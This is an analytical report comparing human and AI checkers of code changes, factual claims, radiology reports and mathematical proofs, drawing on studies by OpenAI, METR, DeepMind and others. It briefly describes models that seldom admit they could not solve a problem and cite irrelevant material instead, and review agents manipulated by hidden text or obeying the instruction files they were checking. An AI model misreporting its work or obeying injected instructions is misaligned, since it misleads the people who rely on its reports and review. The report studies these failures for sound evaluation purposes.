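Suppose a real bug would take 60 minutes to deal with later, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm causes 20 more minutes of unnecessary work. Checking a comment with an 80% chance of being correct saves an average of 48 − 10 − 4 = 34 minutes. If the chance is 20%, the average is 12 − 10 − 16 = −14 minutes, a net loss. Checking saves time on average only when the chance is above 37.5%. If the bug could expose customers' data, catching it would prevent far more harm, and even a warning unlikely to be correct would be worth reading. OpenAI therefore lets developers adjust the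 reviewer's instructions for each project. For checks during model training, where no person has to read each warning, it prefers a reviewer that catches as much as possible.

A higher catch rate can come with much lower precision. In *OpenCodeReview* (2026), a test on 200 pull requests, Claude Code reached its highest catch rate, 28.9%, by writing 4,580 comments, or about 23 per pull request, with a precision of 7.2%. A more selective system using Claude Opus 4.6 had a catch rate of 20.0% and a precision of 33.9%.

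Many earlier reviewers saw only the changed lines and perhaps some surrounding code. With only this information, GPT-5 found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms, because it could not see how the rest of the project used the code. It caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when OpenAI let it search the whole repository and run programs. Training it specifically for review improved it further. The reviewer often still has to guess what the developer intended, as Trębacz notes in a talk of the same title.

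Authors inside OpenAI change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The rate is 46% for pull requests written entirely by Codex and 53% for human-written ones. These rates are much higher than the 16.6% that Zhong and colleagues found, but OpenAI counts any change that addresses the comment, whereas Zhong and colleagues counted only replacement code that authors largely accepted.

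Neither measure shows that a comment was correct. OpenAI hired experienced engineers to grade comments, and Trębacz reports that even they found it hard to judge code they did not maintain. Several times, Trębacz first thought a comment was wrong and found only after an hour's work that it was correct.

The response rate also doesn't count bugs the reviewer missed. In a separate test on problems that people had already confirmed, the reviewer found a smaller share in Codex's code than in human-written code. The same underlying model writes and reviews Codex's code, so the reviewer may have some of the same blind spots as the writer, but the bugs in that code may also be harder to find. Trębacz and colleagues warn of over-reliance, and Trębacz says some developers have begun to treat a clean review as proof that code is safe to release. So far, OpenAI has seen fewer merged changes that later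 need bug fixes.

### Passing the tests and satisfying the maintainers

Neither people nor agents would need to review a code change if automated tests could determine whether it was acceptable. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, has twice compared test results with human verdicts.

In the earlier comparison, METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR staff then examined 15 of its changes and judged none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its main function that the tests had missed. The staff estimated that these four would take an average of 26 minutes each to repair.

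In the later study, METR (2026) recruited four actual maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. In this benchmark, an agent must resolve real issues, and its solution counts as correct if it passes the project's tests. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes and 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier, without being told which were AI-written. The AI changes came from five models, the newest of them Claude Sonnet 4.5.

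The maintainers approved only 68% of the human changes that their own projects had already merged. METR divided each model's approval rate by this figure, so a model with a 34% approval rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's standards, but others broke other code or did not solve the problem.

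The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise a change after feedback. The models are old now, and METR expects that better instructions could fix many of the problems. OpenAI has pointed out that tests can also reject valid solutions, because tests taken from a pull request are sometimes too specific. METR found little sign of this in its sample, where only one of 27 issues had a change that failed the tests but that maintainers accepted.

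The study shows that tests alone are a poor substitute for review. But no model reviewed the changes, so the study doesn't show whether an agent would have found what the maintainers found.

### The case for ending human review

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that agents should take over mandatory review for most changes. People would still approve high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture, and code for which a named person must be legally accountable. The paper presents no new experiment, so its argument depends on whether evidence from other sources supports its premises.

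Its broadest premise is that agents can serve every purpose of review at lower cost, including finding defects, enforcing style and spreading knowledge within the team. For defects this is at least plausible, since Claude Opus 5 found most of the known bugs that human reviewers of public projects had missed. But the best agents in *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) found only about a third of known defects, even with access to the full repository. Monperrus also relies on agents' scores of over 80% on SWE-bench. Those scores measure whether an agent can write a fix that passes tests, and METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of such fixes from earlier models.

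The premise is weakest on questions of need and completeness, where the agents in Yang, He and Zhou's study raised almost none of the concerns that human reviewers did. Monperrus answers that architecture belongs in design documents and separate meetings, not in the review of each change. That may be true of large decisions, but it doesn't cover a reviewer who notices that one instruction is pointless or that a prerequisite is missing.

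Monperrus argues that human review of AI-written code gives no real assurance, because people approve whatever looks right and passes the tests. The rise in approvals without comment at He and colleagues' company fits this argument. But METR's maintainers, who were paid by the hour, rejected many changes that they knew had passed the tests. Yang, He and Zhou also found 139 pull requests with AI-written instructions that both a person and an AI had reviewed. In 78% of them, the person raised a valid concern that the AI had missed. People can evaluate AI-written code when they have time, so the evidence supports only the narrower claim that hurried review gives little assurance.

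The premise that human review cannot keep pace has better support. The load on each reviewer doubled at the company in He and colleagues' study, and no study here suggests a way for people to read several times as much code with the same care. Monperrus predicts that the review queue will then limit how fast a team can deliver, but at this company output kept growing and human scrutiny shrank.

Monperrus claims that the benefits of mandatory human review no longer justify the time it takes, which he estimates at 10–15% of developers' working hours. Whether he is right depends on how many serious problems only a person would catch, which varies greatly with the kind of change. Agent review also takes time, since somebody has to check its comments. The best evidence for Monperrus's view is that the rate of reversals stayed flat in He and colleagues' data, but people were still reviewing some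 of the changes.

Monperrus would replace the human reviewer with an independent agent, or several, and call in a person when they are uncertain. Independence alone does not make a reviewer useful. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), two models wrote solutions to 116 programming problems and then reviewed them without running the code. The figures are the shares of solutions that passed the tests afterwards:

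| Writer | No review | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 91.4% |

Claude's review improved GPT-5.5's work a great deal, but GPT-5.5's review made Claude's work worse. The problems were short and self-contained, but the results show that a weaker reviewer can break correct code.

Calling in a person also works only if the agents recognise when they are uncertain. In one case reported by Yang, He and Zhou, an instruction file referred to a directory that did not exist, and OpenCode praised the file for describing the folders correctly. Monperrus accepts that text hidden in a change could manipulate the agent reviewing it, and that nobody has a complete defence. Instruction files create a similar problem without an attacker, because an agent may load the file under review as its own instructions.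 Yang, He and Zhou report several cases in which the agent obeyed the rules it was supposed to check.

Such files also show that Monperrus's exceptions would be hard to apply. He reserves human approval for high-risk changes, but 69% of the instruction changes were part of larger pull requests, most often alongside ordinary code. In a third of all the pull requests, reviewers commented on the other files but not on the instructions.

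## Checking factual claims

Unlike reviewers of instruction files, who often have no outside standard to consult, people checking factual claims can usually search for evidence for or against them. Even the latest models still need such checks. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites an October 2026 leaderboard on which the latest models from four leading companies had hallucination rates of 6.5% to 19.2%, even with access to the source document. In September 2026 a US appeals court, the Tenth Circuit, proposed requiring a person to verify the authorities and quotations in any filing prepared with generative AI. The proposed rule depends on people being good at this kind of checking, which the experiments only partly support.

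### SAFE and the freelancers

In 2024, Google DeepMind argued that a language model could already check facts better than human annotators. Its Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, or SAFE, uses a language model to split a long answer into individual facts, search Google for each one, and decide whether the results support it. VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking* reports that SAFE gave the same verdict as human annotators on 72% of roughly 16,000 facts and cost about a twentieth as much.

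The researchers then re-checked a sample of 100 disagreements and found SAFE right in 76 of them. If that share holds for all the disagreements, people were right in at most 24% of them, and SAFE was more accurate overall by at least 0.28 × (76 − 24), or about 15 percentage points. Re-checking disagreements can't reveal mistakes that SAFE and people both made, but those mistakes don't affect this gap.

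DeepMind's paper called the performance "superhuman". Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of such claims, objected that this might only mean better than "an underpaid crowd worker", not a real fact-checker. The human verdicts came from freelancers whom Min, Krishna and colleagues paid $15–25 an hour to check short biographies written by models for *FActScore* (2023).

The freelancers' instructions may matter more than their pay. They judged each fact against the English Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the web. If a fact is true but missing from Wikipedia, a freelancer who follows the instructions marks it as unsupported, and that label counts as an error when the fact is re-checked against the whole web. Two freelancers labelling the same material agreed 88–96% of the time, so carelessness probably doesn't explain most of the 28% disagreement with SAFE. The experiment shows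 that a model could take over this labelling job, but it did not test professional fact-checkers.

### How DeepMind's later fact-checker works

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, ran a fuller comparison at DeepMind, and this time the human checkers could search the web. They used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini, then called Bard, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three raters specially trained in fact-checking judged each sentence "accurate" or "inaccurate", and the majority verdict served as the reference label.

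The AI fact-checker is a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers trained on fact-checks written by people. It works in five steps:

1. It splits the sentence into separate claims. If the sentence calls strawberries a good source of vitamin C, one claim is that they contain the vitamin, and another is that the amount is a significant part of what a person needs.
2. It searches the web for evidence for and against each claim, and keeps searching until it has enough to decide.
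3. It selects the most relevant quotations, which must match the search results word for word.
4. It explains what the evidence implies for each claim. Adults need 40 mg of vitamin C a day, and 100 grams of strawberries contain 58.8 mg.
5. It rates each claim and then the sentence, which counts as accurate only if every claim in it is accurate.

The model repeats the whole process 50 times for each sentence. A program discards badly formatted attempts, which leaves about 33 on average. The majority verdict among these is the AI's answer, and the share of attempts that agree with it is the confidence. If 20 of 33 attempts end in "accurate", the answer is "accurate" with a confidence of 0.61. This confidence was fairly well calibrated.

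The human checkers were 475 people from the crowdsourcing site Prolific. Jain and colleagues had screened them for general competence but not for skill at checking facts. After a short tutorial, the checkers judged the same sentences without the AI's help, and each sentence received an average of 5.5 verdicts.

### What routing gained

The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences and individual raters on 75.1%. Panel answers were right on 80.6%, although an appendix to the paper gives 84.7% for the same panels, which is still lower than the AI's score.

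Jain and colleagues then used the panel's answer wherever the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, and the AI's answer everywhere else. This sent 280 sentences, about 15% of the total, to people. On these, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the panels 71.3%. Subtracting them from the totals gives each side's accuracy on the other 1,638:

| AI confidence | Sentences | AI right | Panel right | Right with routing |
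|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 or lower | 280 | 169 (60.5%) | 200 (71.3%) | 200 |
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | 1,513 (92%) | 1,346 (82%) | 1,513 |
| All | 1,918 | 1,682 (87.7%) | 1,546 (80.6%) | 1,713 (89.3%) |

Routing works here because the sentences on which the AI has low confidence are much harder for it but only somewhat harder for people. The AI's accuracy is 32 points lower on these 280 sentences than on the rest, while the panels' accuracy is 11 points lower. On the 280 sentences, the opportunity exceeds the risk by about 11 points. On the rest, the risk exceeds the opportunity by about 10 points, so asking people to decide those as well would make the results worse.

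The gain over the AI alone is 31 correctly judged sentences. The raters gave 5.5 verdicts per sentence at an average speed of about 25 verdicts an hour, so this took about 61 hours of human work, or about two hours for each additional correct sentence judgment. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an undetected error would do.

The researchers chose the threshold of 0.62 because it gave nearly the best result on these same sentences, so 89.3% is probably a little optimistic. The improvement doesn't depend on that exact threshold, since a range of others below 0.74 also beat the AI alone.

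### What to show a human checker

The AI is worse than the people at checking the 280 routed sentences, so it isn't obvious that it could help them. Jain and colleagues tested this with ten separate groups of about 72 raters each. One group had no AI help. Eight saw some combination of the AI's search results, selected evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The last group saw a debate made up of one AI-written argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate.

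The table shows the accuracy of individual raters on the 280 sentences for three of the groups:

| What raters saw | All 280 | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures. The AI was right on 60.5% of these sentences, so 0.605 × 86 + 0.395 × 45 gives the overall 69.8%.

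Showing raters evidence without the AI's conclusions was the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. It helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when the AI was wrong. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did even better when it was right, but far worse than people working alone when it was wrong. This over-reliance cancelled most of the benefit. Showing a verdict and confidence score without the reasoning also caused over-reliance. Neither search results alone nor the debate made a clear difference. The debate required raters to read twice as much text as any other condition, so many may have ignored it.

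Evidence may be safer because it can be sound even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it. Raters over-relied on the AI even though the forms warned them in several places that its material could be misleading. In a side experiment, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their verdicts right. With this incentive, unassisted raters scored 67.1% instead of 61.4% on the sentences the AI got wrong, but those who saw the AI's verdicts and reasoning still over-relied on them.

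The statistical case for evidence is modest. It produced an improvement of six points (p = 0.023), but with nine forms of assistance compared, one could quite easily reach that level by chance. Evidence was also not significantly better than most of the other forms.

Jain and colleagues repeated the evidence condition with 264 raters to get enough verdicts for panels. These panels were right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and routing with them reached 91.3% on the full set. However, people who had taken part before could join this round, while the unassisted panels behind the 89.3% came from the first wave. Some of the two-point gain could therefore come from practice.

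### Practised raters

A later wave used the same pool of raters, who by then had practised on this task and on other teams' fact-checking work. Unassisted individuals were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%, and panels on 85.8%. Both were still below the AI's 87.7%. Routing with the same threshold gave these results:

| Who judged the 280 sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
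| One unassisted rater | 89.7% |
| Unassisted panel | 90.3% |
| Panel with search results and evidence | 90.5% |
| Panel with evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 88.9% |

Evidence no longer made a significant difference, and the full AI output lowered individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. A single practised rater was slightly more accurate than a panel of five or six people had been in the first wave. For this task, training the raters helped at least as much as building them an assistant.

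Routing still helped in every version, which is the more durable finding. But every wave used the same AI and the same sentences, and both are now old. A better fact-checker would probably leave fewer sentences that people can check better than it can, and Jain and colleagues call complementarity a "moving target".

### Specialists checking research reports

Marcus's objection applies to Jain and colleagues' raters too, since they were not professional fact-checkers. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level specialists to check long research reports written by AI. Each specialist had published in the field. They posed the questions that the reports answered, and each chose the three reports they felt most confident about. The researchers hid 143 test claims with known answers among the real claims, and 120 of these contained a planted error, such as a reversed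 cause and effect or a missing qualification.

Working alone, the specialists judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly, whereas rejecting every claim would have scored 84%. They made 56 mistakes and only 23 of the claims were sound, so they must have missed at least 33 of the planted errors. Verifying a single claim in such a report can take hours, so knowledge of the field could not replace the time needed to read the literature.

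An AI agent then checked the same claims. Wherever it disagreed with the specialist, the specialist read its argument and decided whether to change the verdict. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Agent right | Agent wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist right alone | 64 | 23 (specialist kept the right verdict on 19) |
| Specialist wrong alone | 40 (specialist corrected 32) | 16 |

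The agent alone was right on 73% of the claims, and the specialists reached 80% after reading its arguments. Their errors were almost unrelated (phi of about 0.02), so always choosing the correct verdict when the two differed would have given 89% accuracy. The specialists accepted most of the good corrections and rejected most of the bad ones, whereas the Prolific raters had often followed the AI's wrong verdicts. Expertise may explain the difference, but the specialists had also committed to a verdict before they saw the agent's. The 16 errors that both made went uncorrected because nobody rechecked the claims on which they agreed.

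The specialists' accuracy rose to 90.9% after two more rounds with stronger agents. The specialists also had more time with each disputed claim, which may explain part of the gain.

Huang and colleagues also ran SAFE on their benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the underlying model. It judged 55.9% of the claims correctly, slightly below the roughly 59% it would have scored by approving everything. SAFE relies on short snippets from search results, which can be enough to check a date in a biography. But the evidence for a research claim is often spread across a whole paper, and SAFE tends to reject claims when it can't find support. DeepFact-Eval, an agent that queries whole documents in detail, scored 83.4% with the same model and 87.2% with GPT-5. These scores may be somewhat inflated, since the specialists had revised the benchmark's labels partly in response to that agent's arguments.

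### Errors in radiology reports

*Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared how well the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and 12 radiologists found mistakes that clinicians had planted in human-written reports. The study therefore shows how well the model and the radiologists proofread medical text, but not how well either would catch the mistakes an AI makes when it writes a report.

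The main test used 100 Chinese emergency reports, half of which contained a total of 64 errors. Readers could find many of these by comparing one part of a report with another. For example, a report might describe a bone fragment in the left little finger but place it in the right one in its conclusion. Six radiologists and the model worked from instructions alone. The other six radiologists, and the model in a second run, first saw six example reports.

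Without examples, DeepSeek-R1 caught 61% of the errors, and the radiologists caught between 36% and 73%. With examples, it caught 84%, and the radiologists between 52% and 94%. The table breaks down the results with examples, combining the two radiologists at each level of seniority:

| Planted error | Number | DeepSeek-R1 | Seniors | Attending radiologists | Residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
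| Something left out | 12 | 100% | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Wrong word or phrase inserted | 8 | 50% | 94% | 63% | 31% |
| Spelling | 14 | 79% | 93% | 64% | 50% |
| Wrong side of the body | 18 | 89% | 94% | 81% | 81% |
| Dates, units and other slips | 12 | 92% | 83% | 71% | 33% |
| All | 64 | 84% | 89% | 70% | 52% |

The model clearly beat the residents and roughly matched the seniors overall. Its misses followed a different pattern from theirs: it caught all 12 omissions but did poorly on inserted words. With 8 to 18 errors of each type, these differences are only suggestive. The model's strengths also depended on the prompt, and without the examples it caught only 3 of the omissions.

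In this test, the model wrongly flagged something in 5% of the reports, and the radiologists who saw examples did so in 2–5%. Shen and colleagues then ran the model on 800 real, unreviewed reports. It flagged 207, and two senior radiologists confirmed 117 as true errors, a precision of 56.5%, compared with 91.5% on the planted errors. Fewer than half of real reports contain errors, so a larger share of flags will be false than in the test. Most of the serious false alarms were requests for clinically unimportant details in the conclusion, and the radiologists judged 17 of the 90 false alarms to be useful suggestions.

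### Marking the wrong words

In span annotation, checkers mark the exact words that are wrong. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with crowd workers who had passed a qualifying test. The texts were weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports that models had written from data. The researchers graded samples of the marks and judged 49.5% of the models' marks and 45.3% of the crowd workers' marks fully correct. The comparison is inexact because the models' figure also covers a second task, finding propaganda techniques in news articles written by people.

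About half of the models' marks and half of the crowd workers' marks were less than fully correct, so neither set would make good reference labels. Even the models' correct marks had only a 24% overlap with the crowd workers' marks of the same type. In the talk *How (Not) to Find Errors in LLM Outputs*, Dušek (2026), one of the researchers, says that models "tend to nitpick". For example, they flagged rounded numbers as misleading. Some also misread the data. The models were far cheaper, at $3.60 per thousand texts for OpenAI's o3-mini, compared with about $500 for the crowd workers.

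When checking translations, professional annotators agree with one another more than with models. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) used F1 to measure how often two checkers marked overlapping words. Two people scored 0.51, while a person and a model scored between 0.39 and 0.44. The gap was wider for minor errors, where two people scored 0.33 and a person and a model at most 0.17. A model that caught a real error the annotators overlooked would also score lower, so low agreement doesn't show that the models were wrong. Three of the four models also used little or no reasoning, so the results may understate what current models can do.

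## Finding errors in mathematical proofs

Checkers can rarely tell whether a proof is correct by looking things up. A proof is a chain of steps from assumptions to a conclusion, and the checker has to decide whether each step follows from what came before. A summary with one false sentence can still be useful, but one false step can invalidate a whole proof, even if its conclusion is true.

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a flawed proof by DeepSeek-R1. In trying to prove an inequality, the model showed that a certain sum is at least 3 − S/3, where S is another expression, and that S is at least 3. It then substituted 3 for S and concluded that the sum is at least 2. That would follow if S were at most 3, but a larger S makes 3 − S/3 smaller. If S is 6, for example, the model has shown only that the sum is at least 1. The lines around the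 false step are correct and conventionally written, so a hurried reader could easily miss it.

Models also seldom state that they could not solve a problem. Among more than 1,700 incorrect solutions that Dekoninck and colleagues examined, only 114 included such a statement, and OpenAI's o3 wrote all but five of those. In more than 15 solutions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro instead cited the same geometry problem from a 2004 competition at the point where it seemed unable to continue, often when the problem it was solving had nothing to do with geometry.

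A correct final answer is weak evidence that the reasoning is sound. When problems with a numerical answer also required a valid proof, o3's score fell by almost 30%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by only 8%. In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found even larger drops, of up to 65.5 percentage points, on 200 new olympiad-level problems. OpenAI's o1 gave both a correct answer and sound steps on only 8% of them.

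### How people labelled the proofs

The Open Proof Corpus contains 5,062 proofs that six models wrote for 1,010 competition problems. Thirteen people graded them over four weeks. All had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of their country's selection for it. A grader saw the problem, the proof without the model's name, and an official solution if there was one, then marked the proof correct or incorrect and gave a reason. Graders could decline to judge a proof or mark their verdict as uncertain, which they did for fewer than 3% of the proofs. They marked 43% of the proofs correct.

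A proof counted as correct if it would earn at least 5 of the 7 points available in a competition, so it could contain an arithmetic slip or omit an easy special case. It failed if it presented a non-obvious step as trivial, left out long calculations, extended a pattern without proving it, or relied on a theorem that a reader couldn't quickly find online.

Two people graded about 10% of the proofs, and they agreed on 90.4% of these. Most of the disagreements arose because one grader had overlooked an error, not because the two read the rules differently. Dekoninck and colleagues use the agreement rate to estimate p, the chance that a grader is wrong. If two graders err independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

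0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

This gives a p of about 5%. But independence is a generous assumption, since an error subtle enough to fool one grader is more likely than most to fool another. Without it, the average grader's error rate is

error rate = disagreement ÷ 2 + P(both wrong)

The first term is 4.8%. If both graders miss the same flaw in 3% of the proofs, the error rate rises to 7.8%, but the agreement rate stays at 90.4%.

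### Model judges on the same proofs

Dekoninck and colleagues then had model judges grade 292 of the proofs, of which 36% were correct according to the human labels. The table shows how often some of them matched the labels, first with a single verdict and then with the majority of five:

| Checker | One verdict | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| Second human grader | 90.4% | – |
| GPT-5 | 89.3% | 90.8% |
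| Grok 4 | 88.3% | 89.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4% | 88.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.4% | 60.8% |
| Rejecting every proof | 64% | 64% |

The best models matched the labels about as often as a second human grader did. The top three rows can't be reliably ranked, because the margins of error are about three points and the human figure comes from all the proofs with two graders rather than these 292. A small open model that Dekoninck and colleagues trained on the corpus also reached 88.1% with five verdicts.

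Each row measures agreement with a human verdict, so the comparison between models and people is reasonably fair, but agreement differs from accuracy because the verdicts can be wrong. If 95% of the labels are right, a perfect checker would match only 95% of them, and GPT-5's 89.3% match would mean it was right about 94% of the time, assuming its mistakes are unrelated to the graders'. The comparison applies mainly to school-level competition problems. On 560 proofs from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition, GPT-5 matched 83.6% of the labels and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched 70.9%, but there is no human figure for comparison.

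Dekoninck and colleagues do not sort the missed errors by type, so the corpus does not show whether people and models overlook different kinds of false step. It does show that models have trouble with their own mistakes. Three of the four models that judged one another's work were least accurate on their own proofs. o3 correctly judged 77% of its own proofs and 85–88% of the others'. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly judged 92% of o3's proofs, so they were not unusually hard to judge. Giving the judges an official solution made little difference, which suggests that they mostly failed at following the proof rather than at solving the problem.

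Sheng and colleagues built four model judges, each looking for one kind of flaw, and compared their verdicts with human labels. Agreement was 96% for both logical gaps and unjustified rounding, 91% for conclusions drawn from a few special cases, and only 71% for calculation errors. People least need a model judge for these last errors, because ordinary software can redo a calculation.

### Issue summaries and the test for bias

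After several hundred proofs, Dekoninck and colleagues began having OpenAI's o4-mini summarize each proof for the graders and list up to four possible problems. The researchers told the model to mention anything it was unsure about but not to give a verdict. This resembles the format that helped Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers most, which gave evidence without conclusions. The graders said the summaries made them faster and better at finding errors, though no experiment measured either effect.

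After graders began seeing the summaries, their labels did not match o4-mini's own verdicts significantly more often, and Dekoninck and colleagues conclude from this that the summaries introduced no bias toward the model's opinions. The test is too weak for such a firm conclusion. If it included 500 proofs from before the summaries were introduced, it could easily have missed a shift of up to three points. The researchers also kept changing the mix of problems to keep it difficult, which could have hidden a shift. And if the summaries did make graders more accurate, that alone should have raised their agreement with a fairly good judge such as o4-mini. Agreement did not rise significantly, so either the gain in accuracy was small or the test could not detect effects of this size.

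The risk matters because models were later scored against these labels. But Dekoninck and colleagues left the summaries out of the experiments in which o4-mini chose the best of several proofs, where shared mistakes would have done the most damage.

### Cheap judges and disputed grades

A newer study suggests that proof grading no longer needs the most expensive models, at least when the judge has a correct solution to compare with. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, used 1,000 proofs that experts had graded from 0 to 7, with 6 or more counting as a pass. On a sample of 200, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the human pass or fail decision on 87.5% of proofs and Claude Opus 4.7 on 85.5%. GPT-OSS-120B averaged 85.1% over four runs, so the two are about equally good. Grading cost $0.32 with GPT-OSS-120B and $32.45 with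 Claude.

Grayzel then ran three cheap judges on all 1,000 proofs and combined their verdicts in different ways. The human graders had failed 659 of the proofs and passed 341. Grayzel's published rates correspond to these counts:

| Rule for passing a proof | Rejected, of 659 the graders failed | Rejected, of 341 they passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B passes it | 476 (72%) | 16 (5%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash passes it | 596 (90%) | 64 (19%) |
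| At least two of three judges pass it | 552 (84%) | 30 (9%) |
| All three judges pass it | 614 (93%) | 76 (22%) |

Requiring all three judges to accept a proof raises the catch rate but also the number of false alarms. Gemma is lenient and DeepSeek is strict, so model judges do not all err in the same direction. No judge was reliably the best, since Gemma was the worst of the three here but the best on a second collection of 435 proofs.

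With the unanimous rule, the judges passed 45 proofs that the human graders had failed and failed 76 that the graders had passed. To see which side was right, Grayzel had a stronger model, GPT-5.5, grade 40 of these 121 disputed proofs without showing it either side's grades. Its grades matched the human graders' on 22 and the judges' on 18.

The sample contained more than half of the 45 proofs but only a fifth of the 76. When the results are weighted to match all 121, GPT-5.5 agrees with the human graders on about 62 proofs and with the judges on about 59. If GPT-5.5 were always right, the human labels would be wrong on about 6% of the 1,000 proofs, plus any errors that both sides share. That is close to the estimate for the Open Proof Corpus. But 40 proofs are too few for a precise figure, and GPT-5.5 is likely to favour the judges, because models share many errors and one of the three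 judges, GPT-OSS-120B, also comes from OpenAI. The human graders therefore probably did somewhat better than the even split suggests.

Many of the disputes were about how much a flaw should count, not whether the proof had one. Of the 45 proofs that only the judges passed, 32 had a human grade of 4 or 5. The judges could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7, so they had to round a mostly correct proof up to a pass or down to a 0 or 1. GPT-5.5 often accepted the outline of an argument and then based its grade on a single question, such as whether a contestant may cite a classical theorem without proving it.

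A human label for a proof therefore reflects both whether a step has a gap and how much the gap matters, which depends on the grading convention. A proof that scores 5 points counts as correct in the Open Proof Corpus but as a failure in Grayzel's study. Human labels are reliable enough to show that GPT-4.1 is a poor judge of proofs, but not reliable enough to rank checkers that already match them nine times in ten. Neither human labels nor the judges' verdicts guarantee that a proof is correct. Human graders had failed about one in seven of the proofs that all three judges passed.

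### Disagreements about the same error

A person and a model may both reject a proof but describe its flaw differently. In *GTBench*, Nader, Aljabea and colleagues (2026) had three experienced university teachers and a GPT-4o judge grade five models' answers to 11 graduate-level proof problems in graph theory, the study of networks of points and lines. The graders also classified each failure, for example as an invented theorem, the wrong method, a mistake in applying the right method, or an incomplete argument.

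On a problem about cycles of even length, two of the experts found that proofs from four of the models relied on a made-up or misstated theorem, but the GPT-4o judge attributed the failures to the wrong method. On a problem about long paths, the experts mostly found mistakes in carrying out the argument, while the judge mostly classified the arguments as unfinished. The first difference is more serious because a student told to try another method might go on believing a false theorem. Some disagreement is expected, though, because each grader had to choose one category for a proof that might fail in several ways.

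Nader and colleagues measured agreement on the verdicts with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for no more agreement than chance would produce. When the models answered a plain question, kappa averaged 0.68 between two experts and 0.50 between an expert and the judge. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the averages were 0.61 and 0.57, and one pair of experts agreed less with each other than any of the experts did with the judge.

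The judge, GPT-4o, was too lenient in some cases and too strict in others. It accepted 27% of Mistral Large 3's proofs, while the experts accepted 12%. With step-by-step prompts, it accepted none of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's proofs, while the experts accepted 18%. Those answers averaged 7,611 words, and the experts also had trouble finding the argument in them. Nader and colleagues conclude that people must assess graduate-level proofs. Their results support this for GPT-4o, a 2024 model without extended reasoning, but they provide little evidence about current models because the study used only 11 problems and one judge.

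In an undergraduate course, human graders missed errors, and the model graded harshly for the ones it found. In *When LLMs Help*, Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026) collected 30 students' answers to a five-part proof question. A graduate teaching assistant, an undergraduate teaching assistant and a system built from OpenAI's o3-mini each graded every answer with the same scoring guide. The two assistants gave the solution the same quality level 87% of the time. The model agreed with the graduate assistant 67% of the time and with the undergraduate 63%.

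When the two assistants disagreed, one of them had often missed an error. When the model disagreed with an assistant, it had often found a real mistake but treated it as more serious than the assistant did. It also took points off for skipping steps that the course allowed students to skip, and for solving a problem differently from the instructor. On the last part, which built on the earlier ones, the assistants agreed with each other 93% of the time, but the model agreed with either of them only 33% of the time. Unlike the assistants, the model mostly did not make allowances for earlier mistakes that carried through.

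The study covered only student proofs and used one small model and no independent reference labels, but it suggests letting the model point out problems and leaving the grade to a person. Thirteen other teaching assistants ranked feedback without knowing who had written it. Where both human graders had left comments, the thirteen ranked the model's feedback first in 28 of 81 cases, the graduate assistants' in 25 and the undergraduates' in 15. Where neither grader had seen a need to comment, the thirteen slightly preferred to write their own feedback, because the model wrote too much about correct work.

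### A flaw in a cryptography paper

A model can find errors that specialists miss, even in proofs important enough for them to read closely. *When LLM Review Cryptography Papers*, a blog post by the security company zkSecurity, describes a paper by the cryptographers Ziyi Guan and Eylon Yogev, who believed they had built a general method for producing very short evidence that a computation is correct. The method was supposed to need only a standard assumption that a certain mathematical problem is hard. Earlier methods needed idealised models, assumptions that nobody can test, or tools too impractical to implement. Other researchers celebrated the result when it appeared online.

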